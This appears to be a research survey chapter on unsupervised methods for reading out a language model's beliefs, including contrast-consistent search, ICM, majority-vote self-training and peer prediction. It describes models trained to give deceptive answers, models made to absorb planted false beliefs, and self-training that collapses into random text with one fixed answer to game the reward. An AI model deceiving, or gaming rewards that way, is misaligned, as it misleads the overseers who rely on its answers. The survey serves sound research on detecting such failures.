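Beliefs would be much safer to use if models were confident only when they were right. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 70% of the answers it is 70% confident in. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models could be well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the questions were suitably formatted. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated after its initial training but less so after the further training that made it a chatbot.

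Calibration alone doesn't identify mistakes. A model that gets 80 of 100 questions right and assigns 80% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which 20 are wrong. To find mistakes, developers also need the model's confidence to be lower on the wrong answers.

Recent studies suggest that activations add only a little to what developers can already learn from the question and the output. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), activations improved predictions of whether an answer was correct by at most about three percentage points over simple facts such as the question's difficulty, a gain within the noise. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports a more reliable but still modest gain for two models. Adding activations to output signals raised AUROC by 0.03 and 0.06 on multiple-choice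 questions, and by less than 0.01 on a task where output signals already worked almost perfectly.

There is good reason to expect this, because something inside the model must determine whether it answers or declines, while the correctness of its answer also depends on the world. The model may contain nothing that distinguishes a correct answer from an incorrect one. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) cites earlier work in which models had the same kind of internal state when recalling false information as when recalling true information. A model's internal state may show that a question is obscure, but it can't reveal a mistake the model has learned as fact.

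### What a change of target would gain

Suppose developers have 100 hard yes-or-no questions. People are right on 60, the model's beliefs are right on 80, and both are right on 50.

| | Belief right | Belief wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People right** | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| **People wrong** | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

If developers replace the human answers with the model's beliefs, they gain 30 correct answers and lose 10. Another 10 stay wrong. The number of correct answers rises from 60 to 80, assuming the readout finds the beliefs exactly.

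Without an answer key, developers see only that people and the model agree on 60 questions and disagree on 40. Of the 60 shared answers, 10 are wrong, but developers can't tell which. On the other 40 questions, the model is right on 30 and people are right on 10. If the model were noticeably less confident on those 10, developers could use the human answers there and get 90 questions right, which is the most that choosing between the two sources can achieve, because both are wrong on the remaining 10.

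The best possible result depends on how much the model's mistakes overlap with people's. Suppose the model is still right on 80 questions but learned all its mistakes from people, who therefore get the same 20 wrong. Switching to its beliefs then gains 20 correct answers and loses none, which again gives 80. But human answers can't correct any of the model's mistakes, so the best possible result falls from 90 to 80.

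### Sincere mistakes

Training a model to report its beliefs can at best make it sincere. A model trained only on the physics of the 1870s could sincerely report that light travels through the aether, and a perfect readout of its beliefs would give the same answer.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) showed in *Believe It or Not* how easily a model can acquire false beliefs from text. For each of 24 false claims, they had a model write documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the claim as true. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents mixed with ordinary web pages. One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether the model had really absorbed it, they gave the model tasks that didn't mention the claim, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.

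The model used most of the plausible falsehoods in such tasks. It usually stuck to them when the researchers warned that its training had included something false, and when another model argued against them for four turns. Its activations for these falsehoods also resembled those for facts it had learned normally. By these measures the model believed the falsehoods, so a good readout would report them as true.

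The model believed claims less firmly when they contradicted basic knowledge. After training on documents about a false law of gravity, it applied the law in physics problems but could still identify it as false when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated it. It could do so because its other training text about gravity contradicted the false law. If most human writing on a subject shared a misconception, a model trained on that writing would have much less basis for rejecting it.

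## How can a model's beliefs be read out without correct answers?

Developers usually train a probe on statements they know to be true or false. They have no such statements for questions too hard for people to answer. Researchers have therefore developed methods for unsupervised elicitation, which means getting a model's best answers on a task without using any correct answers. These methods rely on patterns that correct answers should follow, such as logical consistency and agreement between well-informed sources.

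### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, look for a direction in a model's activations along which a statement and its opposite always get opposite values. Contrast-consistent search works like this:

1. Collect yes-or-no questions and answer each one both ways, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One version is true and the other false, but nobody needs to know which.
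2. Run the model on both versions and record its activations.
3. Normalise the activations, to remove the difference between the words "yes" and "no".
4. Train a probe to give each version a probability of being true, using only the rule that the two versions are opposites.
5. Combine the two probabilities into one answer per question.

Normalisation matters because the most obvious difference between the two versions is their last word. Suppose some activation averages 10 across the "yes" versions and 4 across the "no" versions. A probe could use this activation to separate the two groups perfectly without detecting which answers are true. The researchers therefore subtract each group's average from its members. A "yes" version with an activation of 11 becomes +1, and a "no" version with an activation of 3 becomes −1. The new values measure how each version differs from the average for versions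 that end in the same word.

The probe multiplies each normalised activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Let $p^+$ be the probability for the "yes" version and $p^-$ the probability for the "no" version. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average of

$$L = \big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term penalizes inconsistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by answering 50% to everything, so the second term rewards confidence, much as the confidence loss does in weak-to-strong training. The second term is zero only if the probe gives one of the versions a probability of 0.

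| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

For the final answer, the method averages $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$. In the first row this gives $(0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85$, so the answer is "yes".

The first and last rows have the same loss but give opposite answers. The search can sort statements into two groups, but the loss doesn't indicate which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored the answers both ways and reported the higher accuracy. Choosing the better score takes very little outside information, but it does use the correct answers, and it means no reported accuracy on a test set could fall below 50%.

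They also describe a way to tell, without correct answers, which of the probe's two groups holds the true statements. Suppose the probe puts "cats are mammals" in one group and "22 + 59 = 237" in the other. If one group holds the true statements and the other the false ones, exactly one of these two statements is true, so "cats are mammals and 22 + 59 = 237" must be false. The group the probe assigns this combined statement to is therefore the false one. This works only if the model can judge combined statements.

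The researchers tested six models on ten datasets, which covered film and product reviews, news topics, reading comprehension, story endings and common sense. They left one model out of the averages because its training had included most of the datasets.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Asking the model | 62.8% |
| Asking, with the cut-off set so that half the answers are "yes" | 67.2% |
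| Contrast-consistent search | 71.2% |
| Probe trained on correct answers | 83.7% |

The gain of four points over the better way of asking varied between models. It was nearly 13 points for T5, while for RoBERTa the search did two points worse. A simpler method did almost as well, scoring 70.1%. It took the difference between the two normalised activations for each question and used the direction in which these differences varied most. Much of the success may therefore come from pairing and normalising the statements, and less from the particular loss.

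In a test closer to the method's purpose, the researchers began their prompts with absurd answers to other questions, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the Moon. This made little difference for most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy when asked directly fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The search on the same model's activations scored 83.8%, slightly more than without the absurd answers. The activations therefore seem to contain correct answers that the model doesn't give. However, a similar prefix with correct answers also lowered the model's accuracy, so the strange prompt may simply have disrupted its output.

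### Labels that predict one another

Contrast-consistent search treats each question separately. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) proposes judging a whole set of labels at once. Its method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for labels that the model can easily predict from one another, and doesn't use activations.

The idea depends on the ability of language models to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. If a prompt shows many statements with correct labels, the model can work out that the labels mark truth and predict the next one confidently. If the labels follow no pattern the model recognises, it can't. For a set $D$ of examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the mutual predictability is

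$$P(D) = \sum_i \ln P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all the other examples and their labels}\big)$$

Each term is the logarithm of a probability, so the sum is at most zero, and a sum closer to zero means the labels are more predictable.

Labelling everything "true" would also make every label easy to predict. Researchers therefore add simple logical rules. For example, two solutions to the same problem can't both be correct if their final answers differ, and reply A can't be better than reply B while B is better than A. If $I(D)$ counts the violations, the score to maximise is

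$$U(D) = \alpha P(D) - I(D)$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much predictability counts compared with consistency.

There are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so ICM searches:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. Draw another example and give it the label that the model finds most likely in view of the labels so far.
3. If this breaks a rule, compare the consistent ways to label the conflicting pair and take the one with the highest score. This can overturn an earlier label.
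4. Keep the change if it raises $U$. If it lowers $U$ by $\Delta$, keep it anyway with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$.
5. Repeat, gradually lowering the temperature $T$, so that the search accepts fewer and fewer steps that lower the score.

Step 4 lets the search escape from a poor set of labels that no single change would improve.

An example run uses four statements: "7 + 5 = 12", "7 + 5 = 13", "6 × 3 = 18" and "6 × 3 = 20". The rule is that exactly one answer to each problem is right. To keep the numbers simple, $\alpha$ and $T$ are both 1, the search starts from a single random label, and the model's probabilities are made up.

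- **Start.** The search happens to label "7 + 5 = 13" true. The model gives that label a probability of 0.3, so the score is $\ln 0.3 = -1.20$.
- **Second statement.** The search draws "7 + 5 = 12", which the model finds more likely to be true. Both statements would then be true, which breaks the rule. The better consistent option is to label 12 true and 13 false, since the model gives each of these labels a probability of 0.8 when it sees the other. The score rises to $2 \ln 0.8 = -0.45$, and the random mistake has gone.
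- **Third statement.** The search labels "6 × 3 = 18" true. Each label now has a probability of 0.85 given the others, and the score is $3 \ln 0.85 = -0.49$. This is 0.04 lower, because a further label adds a further penalty, so the search keeps it with probability $e^{-0.04}$, or 96%.
- **Fourth statement.** If it does, it then labels "6 × 3 = 20" false. Each label has a probability of 0.9, and the score rises to $4 \ln 0.9 = -0.42$.

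Two other complete sets of labels show what each part of the score contributes:

| Labels, in the order above | Probability of each label | Violations | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, false, true, false | 0.90 | 0 | −0.42 |
| All true | 0.95 | 2 | −2.21 |
| False, true, false, true | 0.60 | 0 | −2.04 |

The rule excludes the second set. The third set is perfectly consistent, so contrast-consistent search could not distinguish it from the first. ICM can distinguish them because its labels are the words "true" and "false", and the model has already learned roughly what those words mean.

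### ICM against gold and crowd labels

Wen and colleagues took models trained only to predict text and compared training them further on ICM's labels with training them on other labels. ICM's labels worked as well as gold labels for judging solutions to school arithmetic problems and for TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. For judging which of two chatbot replies is more helpful and harmless, they worked better than crowd workers' labels. Each crowd worker label came from one person, while the test labels were the majority vote of four people, so training on ICM's labels came closer to a group's judgement than training on single annotators' labels did.

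They also tried the method at a larger scale. ICM labelled 6,000 comparisons of chatbot replies. A reward model trained on those labels then labelled the rest of a set of nearly 400,000, and a final reward model was trained on the full set. It scored 75.0% on a standard test for reward models, against 72.2% for one trained on human labels that Anthropic collected for its product. A chatbot trained with the final reward model won 60% of comparisons against one trained with the human-supervised reward model. Another Anthropic reward model judged these comparisons. Both chatbots were far weaker than the model the company had released, which won 92% of its comparisons.

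The TruthfulQA result is weaker evidence than it seems. In a 2026 follow-up, *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues point out that the consistency rule for this dataset used the correct answers. It required two replies to the same question to get the same label exactly when their correct labels matched. If the model recognises one reply as obviously false, it can use the rule to infer the right labels for replies it is unsure about. Wen and colleagues report that removing the rule made results only moderately worse, so this leak doesn't explain all of the success.

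ICM can find only concepts that the model already connects with the task. Wen and colleagues invented a reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, then tested whether ICM could pick which of two poems this reader would think was better. It did no better than chance, because mentioning the sun isn't part of the model's idea of a good poem. This is probably a smaller problem for truth than for personal taste, but it would matter if developers wanted ICM to find a precise concept that people rarely write about.

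### Guessing an author's gender

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on a task where models surpass people: picking which of two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, was more likely to be the man's. Five annotators were right 60% of the time on the test pairs and 54% on the training pairs. ICM reached about 80%, the same as training on gold labels, while a model given the annotators' labels as examples did worse.

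Gold labels for this task are easy to obtain because the bloggers stated their own gender. A developer who wanted to train such a model would use those statements instead of asking strangers to guess, so the comparison makes human supervision look worse than it would be in practice. That doesn't make the result worthless, since any experiment of this kind needs gold labels for scoring. But people often mention their gender in what they write online, so the model's training text probably contained many examples of the connection between people's writing and their gender. It would contain no such examples for a question that nobody has answered.

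The gain from the method may also be small. When Shrivastava and colleagues repeated the test, the model scored about 75% when simply asked, compared with the 65% that Wen and colleagues had reported, and about 78% with gold examples in the prompt. They think differences in the prompt may partly explain the higher score when simply asked. The original prompts ended with a stray space, and after a space these models tend to predict a number instead of a word. On these figures, the model was already far ahead of the annotators without an elicitation method.

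### Repeated few-shot labelling

Shrivastava and colleagues wanted to know which parts of ICM do the work. They found that a much simpler method does nearly as well. It uses few-shot prompts, which show a model some labelled examples before the question:

1. Ask the model to label a batch of statements without any examples.
2. Choose eight of these statements, half labelled true and half false, and put them in a prompt with the model's own labels. Use this prompt to label a new batch.
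3. Put a larger number of the new labels, such as 32 or 128, in a prompt and label the statements of interest.

After each round, researchers can also remove contradictions. When a problem has several solutions, they find the one the model is most confident in, label it and any others with the same answer true, and label the rest false.

The researchers measured success by how much of the performance gap the method closed between a model given no examples and one given many gold examples. Even labels assigned by coin toss closed 53–93% of the gap, depending on the dataset, so much of the benefit came from showing the model what the task looked like. Two rounds of the method with contradictions removed closed 83–100%. When the researchers also fine-tuned the model on its own labels, it closed 91–99% of the corresponding gap for fine-tuning.

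ICM took hours on four high-end chips to label 256 examples, while the repeated prompts could label 1,000 in about 40 minutes. Shrivastava and colleagues also failed to reproduce ICM's results with the original code and settings. On the chatbot replies, the accuracy of ICM's labels rose to about 75% and then fell to 46%, and a developer without correct answers would not have known when to stop.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a theoretical paper, helps to explain why such different methods behave alike. It treats debate, ICM and a simple form of repeated labelling as ways of finding answers that are likely when taken together. ICM predicts each answer from all the others, which is practical for a few fixed options but takes too much computation for open-ended answers. Predicting each answer only from earlier ones avoids this problem.

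The good results depend on small training sets of about 2,000 examples. Training on gold labels improved accuracy by about ten more percentage points when the set grew to as many as 30,000 examples. The simple methods gained less or nothing, and some fell to around 50–55%. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that a model learns something new from a large set of correct answers, while its own labels can only bring out what it already knows. They see no strong reason to expect these techniques to extract superhuman knowledge, since a common human mistake may be just as coherent to a model as the truth. Canavan and colleagues have tested the simple methods on data with such misleading features.

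### Training on the majority answer

Reinforcement learning can also use a model's own answers as supervision. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has the model answer a question 64 times and takes the most common answer as correct. Attempts that reached this answer earn a reward of 1, and the others earn 0. The model answers again after an update, so the most common answer can change during training.

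Training on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition problems, without their answers, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on those problems from 12.9% to 40.2%, or from about 4 of the 30 problems to 12. On a broader set of 500 problems, the model's score rose from 46.7% to 83.4%. In some cases the trained model was more accurate than the original model's majority vote would have been, perhaps because practice on one problem helped with others.

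On GPQA, the graduate-level science questions, the same model fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Guessing would score 25%, so its majority answers were probably wrong on most questions. A stronger model that started at 48.1% rose to 53.0%.

The limits follow from how the reward works. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) analyses the reward with the same idealised formula that Shapira and colleagues applied to human approval. Because only the majority answer earns a reward, each full update multiplies that answer's probability by a fixed factor, then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 100%. Suppose the factor is 3, and a model gives one wrong answer 50% of the time, the right answer 40% and other answers 10%.

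| Updates | Common wrong answer | Right answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| 1 | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| 3 | 96% | 3% | 1% |

Training strengthens the model's initial preference, whether or not it is correct. Here the model started out nearly undecided and became confident in the wrong answer. If the right answer had started at 50%, the same process would have made the model confident in it.

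Taking more samples doesn't correct the majority answer when the model favours the wrong one. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish this problem from a majority that is wrong because of an unlucky sample. Suppose a question has two possible answers. If each attempt has a 60% chance of being right, the majority of 101 attempts is wrong about 2% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time. A larger sample makes both results more certain, and nobody can tell which case applies without outside information. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with difficulty, so models favour the wrong answer more often where help is most needed.

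He and colleagues also trained a small model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, rewarding answers in which it was confident. On 22 of them, training made the model more confident in its preferred answer without changing whether that answer was correct. On the other three, the answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. In a further test, though, the model began to solve two problems it hadn't trained on after training on others for which its highest-scoring answers were mostly wrong.

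Long training eventually destroys the gains. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* that rewards based on majority vote at first worked about as well as gold labels. On a set of 17,000 harder problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the model's self-assigned reward rose sharply. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every question, which earned a perfect reward because that answer always won the vote.

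Other measures of confidence lead to different failures. In the comparison by He and colleagues, rewarding the probability of the whole answer produced very short answers, because each added word lowers that probability. Rewarding low uncertainty per word produced repetition, because a model can easily predict a phrase it has just written. Performance declined more slowly with majority voting, but it still collapsed after about 1,000 training steps, even with the most stable settings the researchers found.

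Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping training at the peak, which a small set of gold labels can identify. Training on small sets of problems also avoids the collapse, as He and colleagues found. Self-training can therefore help get more out of a model on problems where it is usually right. But the early gains may not all come from correct majority answers, since Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which models improved even with spurious rewards.

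### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

Majority voting pays a model for giving the same answer as everyone else. Peer prediction, which economists developed to get honest answers from groups of people, pays for answers that help someone predict what others will say. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. Each round has three roles:

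- The **source** is the model under evaluation, which gives the answer $A_s$.
- The **target** is another model that has answered the same question, with the answer $A_t$.
- The **expert** is a model, possibly a much weaker one, that estimates how likely the target's answer is, both before and after seeing the source's.

The source's score for the round is

$$S = \ln P(A_t \mid A_s) - \ln P(A_t)$$

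The models take turns in the roles, and the source's scores add up over all rounds. The expert has its own score, which rewards accurate probabilities.

For example, the question might be which planet is hottest. The answer is Venus, though many people say Mercury because it is closest to the Sun. The expert initially gives a 50% chance that the target will say Venus, then raises it to 80% after the source explains that Venus's thick atmosphere traps heat. If the target says Venus, the source earns $\ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47$. If the source had instead argued for Mercury and the expert's estimate had fallen to 20%, the source would have lost 0.92. An empty answer that doesn't change the estimate earns 0.

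If the target believes the answer is Mercury, these rewards reverse, and simply stating the truth scores worse than saying Mercury. Qiu and colleagues reply that a well-informed source can also help predict other people's mistakes, for example by mentioning that Mercury is a common guess. But the source then earns its reward for knowing what others believe, which a good human simulator would also know.

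The method has a mathematical guarantee when all the models share the same prior expectations about how everyone's answers are related and the expert reports accurate probabilities. The source's average score then equals the mutual information between its answer and the target's, which measures how much one reveals about the other. Disguising an answer can't add information, so honesty is a best response when everyone else is honest. When everyone is honest, average scores are also at least as high as in any other equilibrium. Qiu and colleagues extend a weaker version of this result to models with different expectations, provided the group is varied and large enough.

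"At least as well" allows ties. If every model swapped "yes" and "no" and the expert knew it, the answers would carry just as much information about one another and earn the same scores. Contrast-consistent search has the same problem with its unlabelled groups. Such a code is unlikely to arise by accident when the expert reads ordinary language, but the guarantee doesn't cover models that coordinate, and the paper leaves collusion to further research.

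The experiments used about 37,000 questions from 85 subjects. The researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter model on deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. Asking a seven-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly worked less well. A direct judge did worse than chance at telling honest from deceptive answers when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction got better at this as the size gap grew, and still worked when the gap exceeded a hundredfold.

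That is an impressive result for so weak an expert, but the conditions favoured it. Four copies of a model supplied the answers for retraining, and only one was instructed to deceive. The other three were probably right on many questions, so true answers predicted the other answers well. The experiment doesn't show what happens on questions where most models share a mistake.

### Checking forecasts and chess positions for contradictions

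Checking for consistency can also reveal errors without identifying the right answer. In 2023, Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr applied this idea to chess, where the best programs are far stronger than any person. Nobody can say whether a program is right to give White a 70% chance of winning in a complicated position. But once castling is no longer possible, mirroring the board from left to right doesn't change either side's chances. If the program gives White 70% in one version and 40% in the other, at least one estimate must be badly wrong. They found such contradictions in a leading chess program, though less often than in weaker systems on other tasks.

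Similar checks work on forecasts long before the outcome is known. The same researchers found that GPT-4 sometimes predicted that a sporting record would get worse over time, which is impossible. Paleka and other colleagues later measured the size of a contradiction by how much money someone could win by betting against the model. Suppose a model gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning an election. If it bets at its own odds, it will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the first candidate wins, and another 60 cents for the same bet on the second. It spends $1.20 and gets back at most $1, so it loses at least 20 cents whoever wins.

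They found that models with fewer contradictions also tended to make more accurate forecasts, as measured by the Brier score once the outcomes were known. The checks can therefore help compare forecasters before the outcomes are known. But they can't show that a forecast is accurate, because a model that gives each of two candidates a 50% chance is consistent even if one of them is certain to win. Using the checks as a reward is also risky, since a model can become more consistent without becoming more accurate, as the models that learned to repeat one answer did.

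### Models that read activations

Contrast-consistent search gives a probability for each statement that a researcher thinks to test. A newer approach is to train one language model to answer open questions about the activations of another. Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt described a version called LatentQA in 2024:

1. Give the first model a prompt whose contents are known, such as an instruction to speak like a pirate, and record its activations.
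2. Insert these activations into a second model, often a copy of the first, in place of some of its own.
3. Ask the second model a question such as "What role is the model playing?" and train it to give the known answer.
4. Insert activations whose meaning is unknown, and ask about those.

In 2025, Adam Karvonen and colleagues trained similar readers, which they called activation oracles, on a wider range of tasks. The readers could recover facts a model had learned through fine-tuning, even when those facts didn't appear in the prompt and the readers had never trained on a fine-tuned model's activations.

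This approach does need correct answers, but only about prompts and texts that the researchers chose, so they are easy to produce. Using the reader on a hard question then relies on easy-to-hard generalisation. A reader that is also a capable language model can fill gaps with plausible guesses, and its reply will be equally fluent whether it comes from the activations or from guesswork.

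## How can we tell whether a readout has found what the model believes?

Burns and colleagues based contrast-consistent search on the assumption that few features of a language model besides truth take opposite values for a statement and its negation. If many other features do, a probe could achieve the lowest possible loss and still track something other than the model's beliefs.

### Any yes-or-no feature fits the loss

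Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that every yes-or-no property of a question fits the loss as well as truth does. Take a property that has nothing to do with the answer, such as whether the question contains an odd number of letters. Let $h$ be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. A probe could give the "yes" version of each question the value $h$ and the "no" version the value $1-h$. Its loss on that question is then

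$$L = \big[h - (1 - (1 - h))\big]^2 + \min(h,\ 1-h)^2 = 0$$

The first term is zero because the two values add up to 1, and the second is zero because one of the values is always 0. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, even though its final answer to each question is $h$, which depends only on the number of letters.

A related theorem covers probes that give probabilities between 0 and 1. Suppose a probe gives the "yes" version of a question 0.9 and the "no" version 0.2, so its answer is "yes". Subtracting both values from 1 gives 0.1 and 0.8, which changes the answer to "no" but leaves the consistency term at 0.01. The original confidence term changes slightly because it favours low probabilities for no good reason. Farquhar and colleagues correct this, so the total loss stays the same. The same subtraction can be applied to any subset of the questions, so for every possible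 set of answers there is a probe with the same loss.

These theorems show that such probes exist, but training may never find them. A simple probe can only use information that the activations contain in a simple form, and they probably don't contain the number of letters. We therefore need experiments to learn which feature a probe finds.

### Finding "banana" and finding Alice

Farquhar and colleagues ran most of their main experiments on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. In one, the model read film reviews, each followed by a claim that it was positive or negative. The researchers added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. They then trained 50 probes with contrast-consistent search, each from different random starting weights.

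On the original prompts, the probes were good at telling positive reviews from negative ones. On the prompts altered by adding "Banana" or "Shed", their accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing. Many of them instead perfectly separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts. Two simpler methods that sort activations without labels also found the added words.

It may seem odd that the search can find a word that appears in both versions of a prompt, since the two versions are supposed to get opposite values. It can do so if the activations also represent the combination of the added word and the label:

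| Added word | Value for the "positive" version | Value for the "negative" version | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shed | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The values in each row are opposites, so the loss is zero, and the final answer depends only on the added word.

Real data rarely contains anything so artificial, but it often contains other people's opinions. In the next experiment, each prompt described a character, Alice, as an expert whom everyone agrees with, then gave her verdict on the review, which was chosen at random. The probes learned to detect Alice's verdict and classified the reviews themselves poorly. With a model trained to follow instructions, the result was similarly clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

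The probes didn't track the sentiment of the review. They may have found the model's representation of what Alice believes, but Farquhar and colleagues point out a simpler possibility, that the probes detected whether the word in Alice's verdict matched the word at the end of the prompt.

Another experiment made word-matching less likely. Alice sorted texts by topic and got every example right except those about companies, which Alice mislabeled out of dislike for capitalism. The probes then had to classify new texts on which Alice had given no opinion. They did well on topics other than companies. On texts about companies, nearly half the probes gave the answer Alice would have given, while the rest were mostly correct. The simpler methods usually stayed accurate even on companies.

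In that experiment, a developer who trained several probes would have seen them disagree and could have concluded that something was wrong. The probes trained on Alice's explicit verdicts consistently found the same wrong feature, so comparing them would not have revealed the error.

The wording of a prompt can affect the results even when nobody adds a distraction. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, accuracy improved when the prompt introduced a Professor Smith who interprets questions literally and avoids myths. The same instructions also helped without the professor. On other models, the differences were less systematic. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such instructions shouldn't affect a method that detects knowledge. This standard is a little strict, because a question about broken mirrors could be about superstition or about glass, and the instructions settle which.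 But a developer without correct answers would not know which prompt to trust.

### Could more constraints single out the belief?

Burns anticipated part of this problem, but expected a model to represent only a few things that behave like truth, so researchers could list them all and use further facts to choose between them. Each well-chosen yes-or-no fact halves the number of candidates, so three facts are enough for eight candidates and ten for about a thousand. Burns guessed that one to three facts would usually be enough.

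Farquhar and colleagues expect far more candidates. A model can predict internet text better if it represents what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and many of those sets of beliefs are about as consistent as the truth. Adding more rules of logic would exclude the distinction between banana and shed, but it might not exclude the beliefs of a well-informed character.

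Nobody has counted these features in a large model, so the disagreement remains open. A recent result gives some support to Burns's hope. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compares a probe for truth with one that separates claims people believed in a given era from claims they thought false. The two probes' directions are nearly at right angles, so at least in these models, truth and the beliefs of an era are distinct features. But the paper warns that its truth probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is instead of whether the model believes it.

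Attempts to exclude distractions have had limited success so far. In 2024, Walter Laurito and colleagues proposed Cluster-Norm, which sorts the pairs of activations into groups and normalises each group separately. If one group contains the "Banana" prompts and the other the "Shed" prompts, this should remove the difference between them. When Canavan and colleagues tried Cluster-Norm on mathematics problems with a character's opinion added, it was not noticeably better than the original normalisation.

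### Tests closer to real use

Canavan and colleagues then asked whether methods without correct answers would cope with data like that on which developers might want to use them. They argue that earlier tests were too easy in three ways:

- **No stronger distraction.** In most test data, truth is the most noticeable difference between statements. In real data, something else may stand out more.
- **Balanced examples.** Test data usually contains about as many true statements as false ones. A developer looking for rare malicious code would have mostly harmless examples.
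- **Answerable questions.** Every question in the usual tests has an answer that the model could give. Real questions may be too hard for the model or have no factual answer.

The researchers tested methods based on prompts and on probes, using Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. These models had learned only to predict text, and answered without reasoning first. Besides the unsupervised methods, the researchers tried easy-to-hard generalisation, training a probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger and then applying it to the harder task. They also gave the unsupervised probes help that real developers would lack, using the correct answers to decide which end of each probe's scale meant "true".

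To test for distractions, Canavan and colleagues took school arithmetic problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, and made one of the two stand out at random. The size of the effect depended on the feature:

| Added feature | Effect on most methods' accuracy |
|---|---|
| A professor agrees with one solution | Fell by more than 10 percentage points |
| One solution has unusual punctuation | Changed by less than 5 points |
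| One solution is in the past or future tense | Changed by less than 2 points |

The professor's effect is partly understandable, because in ordinary text a professor's answer to an arithmetic problem is good evidence, and a model that can't solve the problem without writing out the steps might reasonably rely on it. Here the professor was right only half the time, and an unsupervised method had no way to detect that.

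Two further datasets already contained distractions, and asking a clear question in the prompt was not always enough to keep a readout from tracking them. One dataset consisted of political statements rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method's answers agreed more with its political leaning than with its accuracy. The only exceptions were methods that combined many probes. The other dataset contained comments from news sites. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, all but one method gave answers that matched its toxicity about as well as its explicitness, or better.

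A readout that mostly tracks a claim's political leaning can't replace human judgement on disputed political questions. If people disagree about the claim because of their own leanings, the readout won't help developers settle the dispute.

### Unbalanced data and unanswerable questions

On arithmetic, when every solution in the training data was wrong, contrast-consistent search did as well as on balanced data, or better. This was unexpected because every version ending in "yes" was then false and every version ending in "no" was true. Subtracting each group's average, which is meant to remove the difference between the words, should therefore also have removed the difference between true and false. The method did significantly worse when every solution in the training data was correct. Canavan and colleagues don't explain why the two cases differ.

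The results were worse on a more realistic task. Each example was a series of ten computer commands, and a method had to recognise which series downloaded and ran a harmful program. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no unsupervised method had an AUROC above 0.75.

The probe trained on comparing numbers performed much better here. With the larger model, it reached an AUROC of 0.87. The balance of the training data did not affect it, because it used none of that data. With the smaller model, the same kind of probe reached only 0.67, while contrast-consistent search on balanced data reached 0.75. A probe may therefore need a capable model before what it learns from comparing numbers applies to computer security. The probe's success with the larger model did not extend to the political statements or to questions without a factual answer.

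The results on the commands also call for caution because a weaker model had written at least one step in 58% of the safe examples but none in the harmful ones. A readout could have gained some of its score by recognising that model's style. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary of the research, Canavan and colleagues attribute the methods' low scores, even on balanced data, to distracting features such as answer length.

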